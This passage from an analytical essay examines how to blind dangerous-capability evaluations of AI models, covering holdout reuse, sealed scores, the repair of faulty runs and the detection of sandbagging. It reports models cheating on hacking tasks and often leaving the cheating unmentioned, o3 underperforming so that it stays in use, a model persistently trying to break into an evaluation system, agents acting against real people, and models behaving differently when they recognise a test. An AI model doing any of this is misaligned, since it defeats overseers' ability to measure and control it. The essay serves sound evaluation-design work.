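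Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to ask more questions safely, which they call the reusable holdout. Applied to elicitation, their main algorithm, Thresholdout, would work like this:

1. An elicitor submits a configuration, and the algorithm compares its average score on the development set with its average score on the held-out set.
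2. If the gap is smaller than a set tolerance, to which the algorithm adds random noise, it returns the development score and nothing else.
3. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that changing any single item in the data barely changes the probability of any answer. An elicitor therefore cannot learn much about a particular held-out task or fit a configuration to it. The elicitor can ask a number of questions exponential in the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of times the elicitor overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork and colleagues also describe an experiment on synthetic data in which a classifier overfitted when the researchers reused the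 holdout in the usual way, but not when they used Thresholdout.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities would get little from the formal guarantee, because it needs far more tasks than they have. For *m* configurations, an error tolerance of *τ*, a failure probability of *β* and a budget of *B*, one of the sample sizes that satisfies the theorem is

*n* = 1,536 × *B* × ln(4*m*/*β*) / *τ*²

With ten configurations, a tolerance of 10 points, a 5% failure probability and a budget of one, this comes to about a million held-out tasks. Because the theorem covers worst cases, a much smaller set might work well in practice, but the evaluators could not then rely on the proof. They would also have to run every submitted configuration on the whole held-out set, which for a suite like METR's means around 1,000 runs per configuration.

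Thresholdout also does not keep elicitors blind. When it shows that the development and held-out scores are close, an elicitor who knows the development score learns roughly what the held-out score is. The algorithm keeps the final estimate accurate, but an elicitor who wants the model to stay below the threshold would still know when to stop tuning.

Dwork and colleagues offer a simpler principle that small tests can use, which is to count the bits of information revealed about the held-out set. If earlier answers amount to *k* bits, an analyst can have received at most 2^*k* different sets of answers, and the probability of a false result rises by a factor of at most 2^*k*. Suppose a custodian answers three yes-or-no questions before the final test, such as whether the held-out score is more than 15 points below the development score. There are eight possible sets of answers, so the custodian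 can keep the overall error rate at 5% by running the final test at a significance level of 0.625%. Distinguishing a score of 60% from one of 70% then takes about 243 tasks instead of 136. Building that many tasks would be hard but conceivable, so there is reason to limit even brief hints about the result.

### Hidden scores on visible tasks

Hiding the scores may achieve little if the elicitors can see the held-out tasks. *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping: Blinding Outcomes is Neither Necessary nor Sufficient* (Fisher, 2021) demonstrated a similar problem in statistics.

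The paper concerns studies that compare treated and untreated people without assigning the treatment at random. Analysts have to decide which characteristics, such as age or income, to adjust for. Common advice is to decide before seeing the outcomes, so that nobody can pick the adjustment that gives the most impressive effect. Fisher imagines a malicious analyst who follows this advice. The analyst can't see the outcomes, but can see everyone's characteristics and who received the treatment, and knows roughly how the characteristics relate to the outcomes. That is enough to predict which adjustment will exaggerate the effect most.

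Fisher then compares this analyst with one who can see the outcomes. Under certain assumptions, including a treatment effect that is the same for everyone and no hidden differences between the groups, the ratio of their biases satisfies

(bias of the blinded analyst) / (bias of the unblinded analyst) ≥ *ρ*

where *ρ*² is the share of the variation in untreated outcomes that the characteristics can predict. If they predict 25% of it, the blinded analyst can produce at least half as much bias as the unblinded one. In large samples, the two analysts tend to rank the possible adjustments in the same order.

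The blinded analyst can learn the relationship from other data. In some of Fisher's simulations, the analyst learned it from a separate dataset of the same size with visible outcomes. With at least 100 people in each dataset, the ratio of biases was similar to *ρ*² or larger, so when 25% of the variation was predictable, blinding still allowed roughly a quarter of the unblinded bias.

A development set could serve as that separate dataset. Elicitors learn from it which types of task each configuration passes. If they could also read the held-out tasks, they could choose the configuration best or worst suited to that mix, or argue for excluding tasks they expected the model to pass. The custodian therefore has to hide the tasks as well as the scores. Even then, elicitors may be able to guess the sealed score from their development scores.

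The "not necessary" half of Fisher's argument relies on a different way of splitting data. To estimate a treatment's average effect on the people who received it, an analyst divides the treated people into two groups and freely explores one group's data, including outcomes. The analyst uses the findings to choose a method for estimating how treated people would have fared without treatment, then applies that method to the second group and the untreated people. The analyst then subtracts this estimate from the average outcome of everyone who was treated. No outcomes are discarded, because the analyst committed to using that average before exploring. If each available method is unbiased, the result is too, although Fisher cautions that its *p*-values may be wrong.

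Evaluators of AI models cannot reuse their development data in this way, because changing the configuration can change the model's score on every task. They have to leave the development tasks out of the final score, the conventional split that Fisher also accepts as valid. Still, if elicitors have frozen the configuration, and nobody can repeat a run, drop a task or change the grading, showing them the held-out score cannot alter it. Sealing the score is useful to the extent that such choices remain open.

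But Fisher adds that a blinded analyst seems to need bad intentions, or at least self-interest, to produce a biased result, while an unblinded analyst may produce one with good intentions, by second-guessing the method after a surprising result. Blinding therefore protects better against honest mistakes than against deliberate manipulation. Fisher is most concerned about reports to outside decision-makers whose interests conflict with the analyst's. A developer reporting its own test results to a regulator is in much the same position.

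### Few tasks and unlike tasks

The split works best with a large pool of similar tasks, but the most informative tests of dangerous capabilities rarely have one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded task suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost every task. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Suppose a suite has only 12 tasks hard enough to bear on a threshold, and the custodian holds out nine. If the model passes six of those nine, the 95% confidence interval for its pass rate runs from about 35% to 88%, so sealing the score would protect a very imprecise estimate.

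If evaluators keep every hard task for the held-out set and let elicitors tune on easier ones, the two sets will differ. AISI's elicitation protocol, which the International Network cites for its three-way split, lists this among the problems that researchers must handle. An elicitor who tunes on two-hour tasks may never see a model lose track of its notes on the second day of a multi-day task. The held-out score would then be too low, and nobody could find out why until unblinding.

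Writing more hard tasks takes time, and the new tasks may not resemble the old ones. In a forum discussion, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a contributor to METR's work agreed that the suite had too few long tasks. METR had built a new set, MirrorCode, with the research group Epoch, but it turned out less representative of the tasks already in the suite.

Letting elicitors tune on public tasks while hiding scores on private ones is convenient, because elicitors may already have seen the public tasks, but the two sets can differ in other ways. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), about 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving these out made little difference to most models' 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, but it cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. METR attributed this to the model's high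 scores on RE-Bench, one source of the tasks, and considered those scores legitimate. A random split would have spread such tasks across both sets, but it would also have put public tasks, whose contents elicitors could look up, in the held-out set.

Fisher suggests having several analysts explore different parts of the data in isolation and check their results on one another's parts, which might get more from a small pool of tasks. Two elicitation teams could each tune on 50 tasks and have their configurations tested on the other team's 50, so all 100 tasks would contribute to a held-out score. But the teams could not talk to each other, and elicitation would take twice as much work. The developer would also have scores for two configurations, and reporting the higher one would inflate the result again, by about 4 points if both had a true rate of 60% and independent errors.

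### Several snapshots, one held-out set

Developers often test several snapshots, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. Each snapshot tested on the same held-out set gives the developer another chance of a lucky result. Suppose five snapshots are exactly at the threshold, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one clears is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The test is therefore much weaker than its 5% error rate suggests if the developer can release whichever snapshot clears.

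The custodian could correct for this by allowing each snapshot only a 1% chance of wrongly clearing. Telling 60% from 70% would then take about 219 held-out tasks. Using 136 new tasks for every snapshot would take 680 in total, but it would prevent one test's results from influencing the tuning for the next. If the developer has to reuse the same tasks, the custodian can keep every snapshot's scores sealed until the elicitors have frozen the last configuration.

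During that delay, staff may be using an early snapshot inside the company or training it further without knowing that it has already crossed the threshold and needs stronger safeguards. The custodian could tell the people responsible for security about such a result without telling the elicitors, but the elicitors might infer it from new restrictions on the model.

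## How much of the hidden result could evaluators guess anyway?

Elicitors who can't see the held-out scores still see the development scores, and a random split makes the two sets of tasks similar. If they have watched a model solve 60% of the development tasks, they will expect it to solve about 60% of the rest. How well they can predict the final decision from this depends on how close the model is to the threshold.

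### Predicting the sealed score

Suppose a custodian randomly splits 100 tasks into 80 development tasks and 20 held-out tasks. The model crosses the 70% threshold if it passes at least 14 of the held-out tasks. Its frozen configuration has passed 48 of the 80 development tasks.

An elicitor can first estimate the model's true pass rate. If every rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, 48 passes and 32 failures lead to a beta distribution with parameters 49 and 33 (each count plus one). Its mean is 49/82, or 59.8%, and its standard deviation is 5.4 percentage points. The elicitor then allows for luck on the 20 held-out tasks by averaging over all these possible rates, which gives the beta-binomial distribution:

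P(*k* passes) = C(20, *k*) × B(49 + *k*, 53 − *k*) / B(49, 33)

Here C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks from 20, and B is the beta function, which for whole numbers is B(*a*, *b*) = (*a* − 1)!(*b* − 1)!/(*a* + *b* − 1)!. The formula gives 12.0% for exactly 14 passes, 8.0% for 15, 4.3% for 16, 1.8% for 17 and 0.7% for 18 or more, a total of about 27%. As a check, a normal curve with the same mean (11.95 passes) and standard deviation (2.43) gives 26%.

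| Development tasks passed, out of 80 | Chance of crossing the threshold | Chance that the likelier guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| 48 | 27% | 73% |
| 56 | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| 64 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 72 | 99% | 99% |

Someone who had seen no development results would consider all 21 possible scores equally likely and put the chance of crossing at 7/21, or 33%. Seeing 48 development passes would barely change that estimate, while seeing 36 would make the outcome almost certain. Blinding therefore hides the most information when the model is near the threshold, where an elicitor's preference matters most, and little when the model is far from it.

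A larger held-out set makes the result easier to guess, because luck affects the score less. With 100 held-out tasks and the same 48 passes out of 80, the chance of reaching 70% falls from 27% to about 9%. Both figures would be lower if the configuration had been chosen because it scored best among several, since luck inflates the top score.

### Other clues

Evaluators can guess something about a model's results from little information. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could estimate AI systems' test scores from their names, a few public facts and some sample questions. Its estimates were about as accurate as ones based on four graded answers from the system itself on one group of tests, and eight on another. Such an estimate helps someone who has no results, but adds little to 80 development results.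 The estimates were less reliable for systems released after Claude's training data ended, and a model facing a threshold decision is usually new, but its developer's staff know much more about it than its name.

Evaluators could guess more from public benchmark scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two underlying factors explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. They then predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using only older models' scores and a few of each new model's own. The typical error was 9.2 points with one known score and 4.8 with five. These figures somewhat understate the error, because the known scores were counted as predictions with no error. An error of around 5 points would still leave evaluators unsure whether a model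 close to its threshold had crossed it, but not whether a model 20 points away had.

The method needs other models' scores on the same test, and outsiders may not have these for a private test of dangerous capabilities. But the developer has them for its own earlier models. If the previous model scored 66% on the held-out set, and the new one beats it by 10 points on the development set, an elicitor will guess about 76%. Colleagues who use the new model every day can also tell the elicitor how it compares with the old one.

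Transcripts can unblind scorers as well as elicitors, because their style can reveal which model wrote them. *K-Bench* (2026) compared nine models on scientific work, with three AI models as judges, two of which were also among the nine. It removed all names and the cost per token, which can identify a vendor. After it adjusted for each judge's strictness and for the other judges' view of the work, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own work by 0.83 points out of 10, and Grok 4.5 by only 0.11. GPT-5.6 Sol could plausibly have recognised its own style, but it may simply value the qualities its work tends to have.

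The same difficulty arises with human evaluators. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked doctors to compare answers from unnamed AI systems. They based their main analysis on answers without citations, because citation style might reveal the vendor. Length can also be a clue. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) had psychiatrists play patients without telling them which of two models was interviewing them, but one model typically took 60 turns and the other 8.

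### Adding a secret constant

Physicists often need to see whether a change in their analysis moves the answer, without seeing the answer itself. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, describes how the KTeV experiment did this while measuring a tiny effect in the decay of particles called kaons. Its software displayed

hidden value = (±1) × true value + *C*

where the constant *C* and the choice of sign were both random and secret. The constant concealed the size of the result, and the sign concealed whether a change had moved it up or down.

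A custodian could add a secret constant to every total that an elicitor sees. With a constant of 13 points, configurations that pass 50% and 58% of the tasks would appear to pass 63% and 71%. The elicitor would still see the 8-point improvement, but not how far the model was from the threshold. The custodian could not also flip the sign of the totals at random, because the elicitor has to know which configuration is better. An elicitor who wanted a low result could therefore still choose the configuration with the lower total.

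The added constant doesn't hide the development-set score if the elicitor can count successes in the transcripts. Klein and Roodman, quoted in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023), wrote of the same problem in physics that perhaps no blind technique can work where people select the data through "event-by-event human inspection". An elicitor could also find the constant by submitting a configuration that is certain to fail every task, because its true score would be zero and the displayed total would equal the constant.

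The custodian could prevent elicitors from counting passes by releasing a fixed number of transcripts, such as ten failures and ten successes, however many tasks the model passed. That would often be enough to diagnose common faults, but elicitors would miss some rare ones. They could also judge the model's level from the difficulty of the tasks it failed, and the custodian could not fill the quota if the model failed only six. Roodman mentions that physicists can also mix an unknown amount of simulated data into the real data. The custodian could similarly add transcripts from other models, but elicitors might recognise them, and any they did not recognise would lead them to try to fix another model's faults.

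Constants are more promising for comparing two elicitation teams. In the Muon g-2 experiment, which measured the magnetism of a particle called the muon, each analysis group had its own secret offset. According to *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021), the groups switched to a common offset after finishing their analyses and checks, so they could compare results without knowing the true value. A custodian could do the same with two teams' held-out totals. A large gap would suggest that one team had elicited the model poorly, though neither team would know which side of the threshold its total was on.

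### Reporting only "better" or "worse"

The custodian could instead run each new configuration on hidden tasks and report only whether it beats the previous best. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a similar method for machine-learning competitions. The method releases a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so competitors cannot exploit small chance differences. In the worst case, the error from publishing every score grows with the square root of the number of submissions, whereas the Ladder's error grows roughly with the cube root of the logarithm of that number.

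The Ladder keeps scores accurate but does not blind anyone, since it still releases the best score. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) presents an attack that exploits this score. A custodian who gave only one-word answers would reveal less, but an elicitor could still estimate the new model's score by submitting older models whose scores are known. If the new model beats one that scored 66% and loses to one that scored 71%, its score lies between them. To prevent this, the custodian would have to refuse such comparisons, although they are also a sensible way to check for poor elicitation.

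Elicitors would want to know in which subjects a configuration was better, such as virology or chemistry. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains why feedback by subject reveals more than a single ranking. Under a single ranking, only a new record changes the feedback, but with several rankings, many more submissions can set a record in one of them. Even one-word answers would let elicitors tune on the hidden tasks, so the custodian would need another, untouched set of tasks for the final score.

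### Hiding the threshold or the weights

Elicitors who don't know the threshold can't tell from a score of 60% what will happen to the model. If the developer has not published the threshold, the custodian can record it without showing it to the elicitors, but this becomes less effective with each decision. If elicitors learn that a model that scored 66% needed no new safeguards and one that scored 75% did, they know that the threshold lies between those scores. They also know from the start that a lower score is less likely to cross it.

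An elicitor who knows how many tasks a model passed can often estimate its score closely, even if the task weights are secret. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and the custodian has chosen half the tasks at random to count three times as much as the others. The weighted score will typically differ from 60% by only about 2.5 points, because the model will pass a similar share of both halves. Weights make a large difference only if they depend on something that affects success, such as difficulty. If the 50 hardest tasks count triple, and the model passes all the others but only 10 of the hard ones, its score falls to (50 + 30)/200, or 40%. But an elicitor could easily guess that the hard tasks count for more.

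### Making the development tasks easier or harder

Evaluators can guess the sealed score less accurately from development tasks that differ in difficulty from the held-out tasks. This does most to keep them blind when a test is new and nobody knows how large the difference is. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that language models given only descriptions could give useful signals about which tests would be harder, but struggled to predict actual scores.

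Once the custodian has unblinded one model's results, elicitors can estimate how much harder the held-out set is than the development set. Suppose the previous model scored 75% on the development set and 55% on the held-out set. Its odds of success were 3 to 1 and about 1.22 to 1, a ratio of 2.45. If the new model scores 85% on the development set, its odds are 5.67 to 1. Dividing by the same ratio gives 2.31 to 1, or a predicted held-out score of about 70%. The custodian could prevent this by changing the difference in difficulty each time, but the elicitors would still be tuning on tasks unlike those in the held-out set.

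### Separating the people who run the final test

The split procedure already gives the final run to someone other than the elicitors. The STAR collaboration, which studies collisions between atomic nuclei, used a similar separation. Only a few experts had access to the unblinded data, and they took no part in the blind analysis (*Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data*, 2019). After unblinding, reviewers checked that the analysts had used the frozen code.

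Elicitors can still predict the score from their development results, and they may learn more from colleagues. A runner who asks for help with "another refusal", or a manager who suddenly wants more staff on safeguards, may reveal the result. In a small team, people who have seen this model's held-out transcripts may also have to tune the next model.

### Asking elicitors to guess

A protocol could require elicitors to predict the sealed score before the custodian reveals it, as a measure of how well the blinding works. Medical researchers sometimes test blinding by asking patients to guess which treatment they received. In the trials covered by *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, 139 women received a procedure on the lining of the womb and 139 received a placebo. In the treated group, 64% guessed correctly, 13% guessed wrongly and the rest did not know. In the placebo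 group, 52% were right and 29% wrong.

Bang's blinding index subtracts the share of wrong guesses from the share of right ones, which gives 0.51 for the treated group and 0.23 for the placebo group. Random guessing would give zero. According to *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, researchers generally accept an index of 0.30 or less as successful blinding, so the treated group fell short. There is little settled practice to copy. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* notes that most trials do not measure their blinding, and *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials and the Implications for Studying Analgesia* finds no established way to ask people which group they think they are in or to analyse their answers.

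Elicitors' guesses need to be judged by a different standard, because their chance of being right is rarely 50%. If a model has passed 36 of 80 development tasks, they will almost always guess correctly that it falls below the threshold, even if nothing has leaked. The custodian should compare their guesses with the best prediction from the information they were allowed to see. If the model passed 48 of the 80 tasks, the best prediction is that it will pass 12 of the 20 held-out tasks, and its true score will be within one task of that about 46% of the time. Elicitors with no extra information would come that close in five similar evaluations in a row only about 2% of the time, so if they did, the custodian would have reason to look for a leak.

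Asking elicitors to guess at different times could help show where their information comes from. A guess before tuning reflects the model's reputation and public scores, one after tuning also reflects the development results, and one just before unblinding also reflects anything they have learned from colleagues. The endometrial trials randomly assigned women to guess early or late. An evaluation could do the same with elicitors, because an early guess might make them think more about the threshold while they tune.

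A correct guess doesn't show that the knowledge influenced anyone. Schmidgall and colleagues checked for influence by testing whether the model with longer interviews gained more when the difference in length was greatest, and found no significant relationship. A custodian could look for similar patterns in the logs, such as elicitors stopping tuning sooner when they believed the model was just below the threshold.

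## What happens when a sealed run turns out to be faulty?

The split procedure ends with a single run of the frozen configuration on the held-out tasks, after which the custodian seals the scores. Part of that run will often go wrong because a task environment crashes, a grader rejects a correct answer, or the model refuses something it could have done. Someone then has to decide which attempts to repair, repeat or leave alone, and each decision can change the score. If they know the score, they face the same pressures as an elicitor who can see it, but hiding it from them may mean they never notice the fault.

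### Faults that the score brings to light

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on 40 hacking tasks. The results were unexpectedly low, so the researchers read some transcripts and found that the model had declined important steps as too dangerous or had stopped partway. A search for words such as "sorry" caught only some of the refusals. If a custodian had sealed the scores, the low results could not have prompted the researchers to read the transcripts.

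Surprise is a poor guide to faults, though, because it depends on what the evaluators expected. A team that hoped for a low score would have had less reason to open the transcripts. Sealing the results removes this source of bias but also a useful warning, so evaluators need other ways to find faults.

Evaluators can find some faults before the final run. Kirgis and colleagues examined a test in which agents act as customer-service staff for an airline. They started with tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks on which more capable agents did worse than weaker ones. They eventually judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. For example, some expected answers broke the airline's policy, and some database entries contradicted each other. These faults were in the tasks rather than in any one model, so a custodian could look for similar ones by running older models on the held-out set before the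 new model is ready.

Degraded serving is harder to spot. The International Network warns that a model may perform below its normal level because the company hosting it has compressed its weights or changed a setting. It advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores, but a new model may have none. Instead, the person running the final test could repeat some development tasks in the same session, which would reveal nothing about the held-out tasks. If the configuration passed 60 of 100 attempts during tuning but only 40 of 100 in the final session, the drop would be about 2.9 standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance.

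Other faults would be easy to miss even if evaluators could see the score. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. According to Dubois and colleagues, researchers discovered only later that its error messages had shown models a file path containing the word "benchmark". METR found a mistake in the statistical model that converts task results into time horizons. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less.

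### METR's rule for the final run

METR's 2024 guidelines, which separate spurious failures from real ones and from tradeoffs, include a rule for this stage. METR asks evaluators to read every final run in which the model fell short of the best possible score and to write down why. They must correct each spurious failure in one of three ways:

- fix the cause and rerun the task;
- patch over the failure and let the model continue from that point;
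- count the run as a success.

They treat a tradeoff the same way if they decided during tuning to patch it. Real failures still count as failures. A third party can then check the transcripts to confirm that every run counted as a failure has a summary and that the rule allows it to be counted. The rule allows a real failure to be counted, for instance, if the elicitors tried to fix it on the development set and could not.

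Under the guidelines, evaluators also should not use their discretion over excluding or rerunning attempts to lower the total score. METR treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. This rule guards against a developer using exclusions or reruns to stay below a threshold, but it does not prevent them from biasing the score upward.

An evaluator can produce that bias through honest mistakes. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of passing each of 100 tasks and fails about 40. The evaluator wrongly blames ten of those failures on faults in the run and reruns the tasks. About six will pass the second time, so the expected score rises from 60% to 66%. If the evaluator instead counts all ten as passes, the expected score rises to 70%.

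METR's guidelines also cover spurious successes, such as a wrong answer that a faulty grader accepts. But they set stricter conditions for overturning these, because a developer could game the test by declaring many successes spurious. Evaluators should alter and rerun such a task only if a clear bug makes it differ from its specification, or if new tests on people show that it has become significantly easier. The third party's check covers only the runs counted as failures.

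Leaning upward may still be the safer error, but how far it distorts the result depends on how many of the passes are false.

### Passes the model did not earn

AISI uses "cheating" to mean reaching a goal through a shortcut that the task forbids or should not permit, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. Researchers used an AI monitor to search transcripts of hacking tasks and found that all five models had attempted to cheat (AISI, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, 2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. Rates did not clearly rise or fall with capability, and the monitor may have missed some cases.

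Many of these attempts to cheat presumably failed, and failed attempts do not inflate scores. AISI reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand and knows of no successful cheating in them. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, checked for answers taken from the internet on 40 hacking tasks, it found three false passes by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by the other models.

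Evaluators cannot rely on models to report the problem. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often had not mentioned it in their written reasoning. So someone has to read the transcripts of passes, including those that look unremarkable.

METR's (2026) time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was scored. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. If cheating attempts count as failures, which is METR's standard practice, the model's 50% time horizon is about 11 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours but leaves no data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied partly on other test scores and the long-term trend to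 conclude that the model had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### How checking one side changes the result

This can affect a threshold decision. Suppose the threshold is 70 passes out of 100 held-out tasks, and the first run gives 68 passes and 32 failures.

Eight of the failures are spurious. Five are crashes, and three are correct answers that the grader rejected. The model passes three of the crashed tasks on a second attempt, and regrading turns the three rejected answers into passes. Five of the original passes are false, because the model found the answers instead of working them out. Once the evaluators close the loopholes, the model solves two of those five tasks properly.

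| Attempts checked | Treatment | Passes | Crosses the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leave the score alone | 68 | No |
| Failures only | Rerun crashes and regrade answers | 74 | Yes |
| Failures only | Count all eight as passes | 76 | Yes |
| Suspicious passes only | Count false passes as failures | 63 | No |
| Both | Repair failures and count false passes as failures | 69 | No |
| Both | Repair failures and rerun false passes with loopholes closed | 71 | Yes |

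Even evaluators who check both sides can reach opposite conclusions. Counting a false pass as a failure is quick, but the model may have been able to solve the task without exploiting a loophole. A rerun measures ability better, provided the model doesn't find another loophole.

METR encountered both effects with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In METR's main analysis, which counted clear cases of cheating as failures, the time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR then reviewed failed runs by an earlier version of the model and identified seven problematic tasks. Excluding them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, while counting cheating as success in the main analysis would have raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR called reviewing only failed runs "a highly biased procedure". Neither change affected METR's conclusions, and excluding the same tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by about the same proportion,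 so the comparison between the two models held. But either change would have taken the model past a capability threshold of three hours.

Excluding tasks can change a score substantially even when the tasks are sound. Kirgis and colleagues measured the share of airline tasks that agents could pass five times out of five. After they excluded the 25 faulty tasks, the average for 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average below 2% on the excluded tasks. Removing 25 sound but equally hard tasks would have raised the score just as much, so evaluators need evidence of a fault from the task itself, not just a low pass rate.

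### Repairing a run without seeing the total

A blinded repair step could work as follows:

1. **Fix the categories.** Before the final run, the custodian records which faults qualify for repair, what evidence each requires and what the remedy will be. CAISI already gives its AI reviewers a list of known cheating risks for each test.
2. **Watch the run.** An operator restarts crashed tasks under a fixed rule, for example whenever the environment fails before the model has submitted an answer.
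3. **Prepare the logs.** The custodian removes the model's name, the grader's verdicts and all totals, then selects passes and failures for review at the same rate.
4. **Review the transcripts.** Two reviewers, who do not know the total or, if it is unpublished, the threshold, independently assign each transcript a fault category or none. A third settles disagreements.
5. **Make the repairs.** The operator applies each remedy to every run that the fault could have affected, including passes.
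6. **Record every rerun.** The log gives the reason, the person who approved it, and the results before and after. The custodian seals the original score along with the repaired one and later reveals both.

The equal rate in step 3 matters because reviewers will sometimes mistake ordinary attempts for faulty ones. Suppose a model passes a task with probability *p*, and evaluators wrongly rerun a share *f* of both passes and failures. Rerunning failures raises the expected score by (1 − *p*) × *f* × *p*, and rerunning passes lowers it by *p* × *f* × (1 − *p*), so the two effects cancel. In the earlier example with a 60% pass rate, rerunning ten of the 40 failures gained six passes. Rerunning the same share of the passes, 15 of 60, would lose six.

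Reviewers could still estimate the total by counting successes in the transcripts. The custodian could prevent this by dividing the transcripts among several reviewers and mixing in some from other models, then ignoring the labels on the extra ones.

People can't closely read a thousand long transcripts, and AI reviewers make mistakes. On the airline test, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, while Kirgis and colleagues judged 25 faulty. Human reviewers also disagree, and a separate team at Amazon reached the same verdict as Kirgis and colleagues on only 41 of the 50 tasks. AI reviewers could shortlist transcripts for people to judge, as long as people also read a sample of those the AI did not flag. Dubois and colleagues recommend that human raters ideally see neither the AI's labels nor the results the researcher expects.

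Some faults will fit none of the categories, and reviewers can mark these as "other". The custodian can ask a general question about the remedy, such as whether the grader should accept answers in different units. The operator then regrades every run under the new rule. If the fault is in the scaffold, the elicitors may have to repair it. The custodian can show them the bug by reproducing it on a development task, without saying how many held-out tasks it affected.

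The operator also has to watch for danger while the model is running. One of AISI's hacking tasks was impossible to solve because of a configuration error, and the model tried so persistently to get into the evaluation system that it set off a security alert. A pass/fail total would have recorded only a failed task. AISI's *Incident Report* describes another case, in which security staff noticed unusual data transfers in July 2026 and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations. Sealed scores must not delay the response to such an event, so the rules also need to allow emergency unblinding.

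The custodian should compute the score under each reasonable treatment of the faults. If some scores are above the threshold and others below it, a rule recorded in advance could require the developer to treat the model as having crossed it until better tests are available. Such a rule would have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol for any threshold between about 11 and 270 hours.

### Sandbagging and test awareness

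A deliberate mistake can look like an honest one, so reviewers may miss sandbagging even if they read every transcript. Evaluators can also compare scores from different conditions, such as a version of the test that looks artificial and one that resembles ordinary use. A model that scores higher on the realistic version may be sandbagging on the artificial one. But if the custodian has sealed the scores, someone needs permission to compare them.

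There is good evidence that frontier models can recognise tests. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), of the evaluation group Apollo Research, put the rate of such awareness at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the awareness and decreased when they added it. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes similar experiments on models with public weights, in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. The International Network points out that a model may be aware of being tested without mentioning it, so its silence proves little.

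These experiments mostly concern how models behave, such as whether they comply with harmful requests. There is less evidence that models sandbag, or deliberately do worse on tests of ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which Apollo found OpenAI's o3 underperforming on scientific questions so that it would remain in use. METR found no sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but called its evidence weak. In February 2026, METR warned that capable models may hold back on tests of this kind, and it has improved its monitors for detecting this.

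Elicitors should see these comparisons on the development set, because they need to know whether changing the prompt or setting brings out a hidden ability. On the held-out set, an analyst who takes no part in elicitation could compare the two conditions without seeing the total, because the tasks the model passes in both cancel out, as they do when elicitors compare two configurations.

If the analyst concludes that the model was sandbagging, the custodian has to tell the elicitors that the score is invalid, which reveals that it was probably too low. The elicitors will then need to tune again and use fresh held-out tasks for the final measurement. The custodian should also record beforehand which condition supplies the official score, because choosing the higher-scoring one afterwards would inflate the result.

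Another check does depend on the score. A model that scores far below what its public benchmark results predict may be sandbagging, or the run may be faulty. The custodian could calculate an expected range before the final run and tell the analyst only whether the sealed score falls below it. Information about training can also help without revealing any scores. When evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurances that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

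None of these comparisons can rule out sandbagging. Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that, under the assumptions of a formal model of testing, an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. Comparisons can expose a model that imitates imperfectly or performs differently when it thinks nobody is testing it. A model that underperformed consistently in every condition would pass them all, and showing everyone the scores would not expose it either.

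## Who could keep the scores and decide when to open them?

The custodian's duties, from dividing the tasks to supervising repairs, give it considerable power over the result. A custodian who wanted the model released could leave uncorrected a mistake that lowered the model's score, or hint to the elicitors that further tuning would be unwise. Sealing the scores therefore helps only if the custodian has less reason or less opportunity than the elicitors to steer the result.

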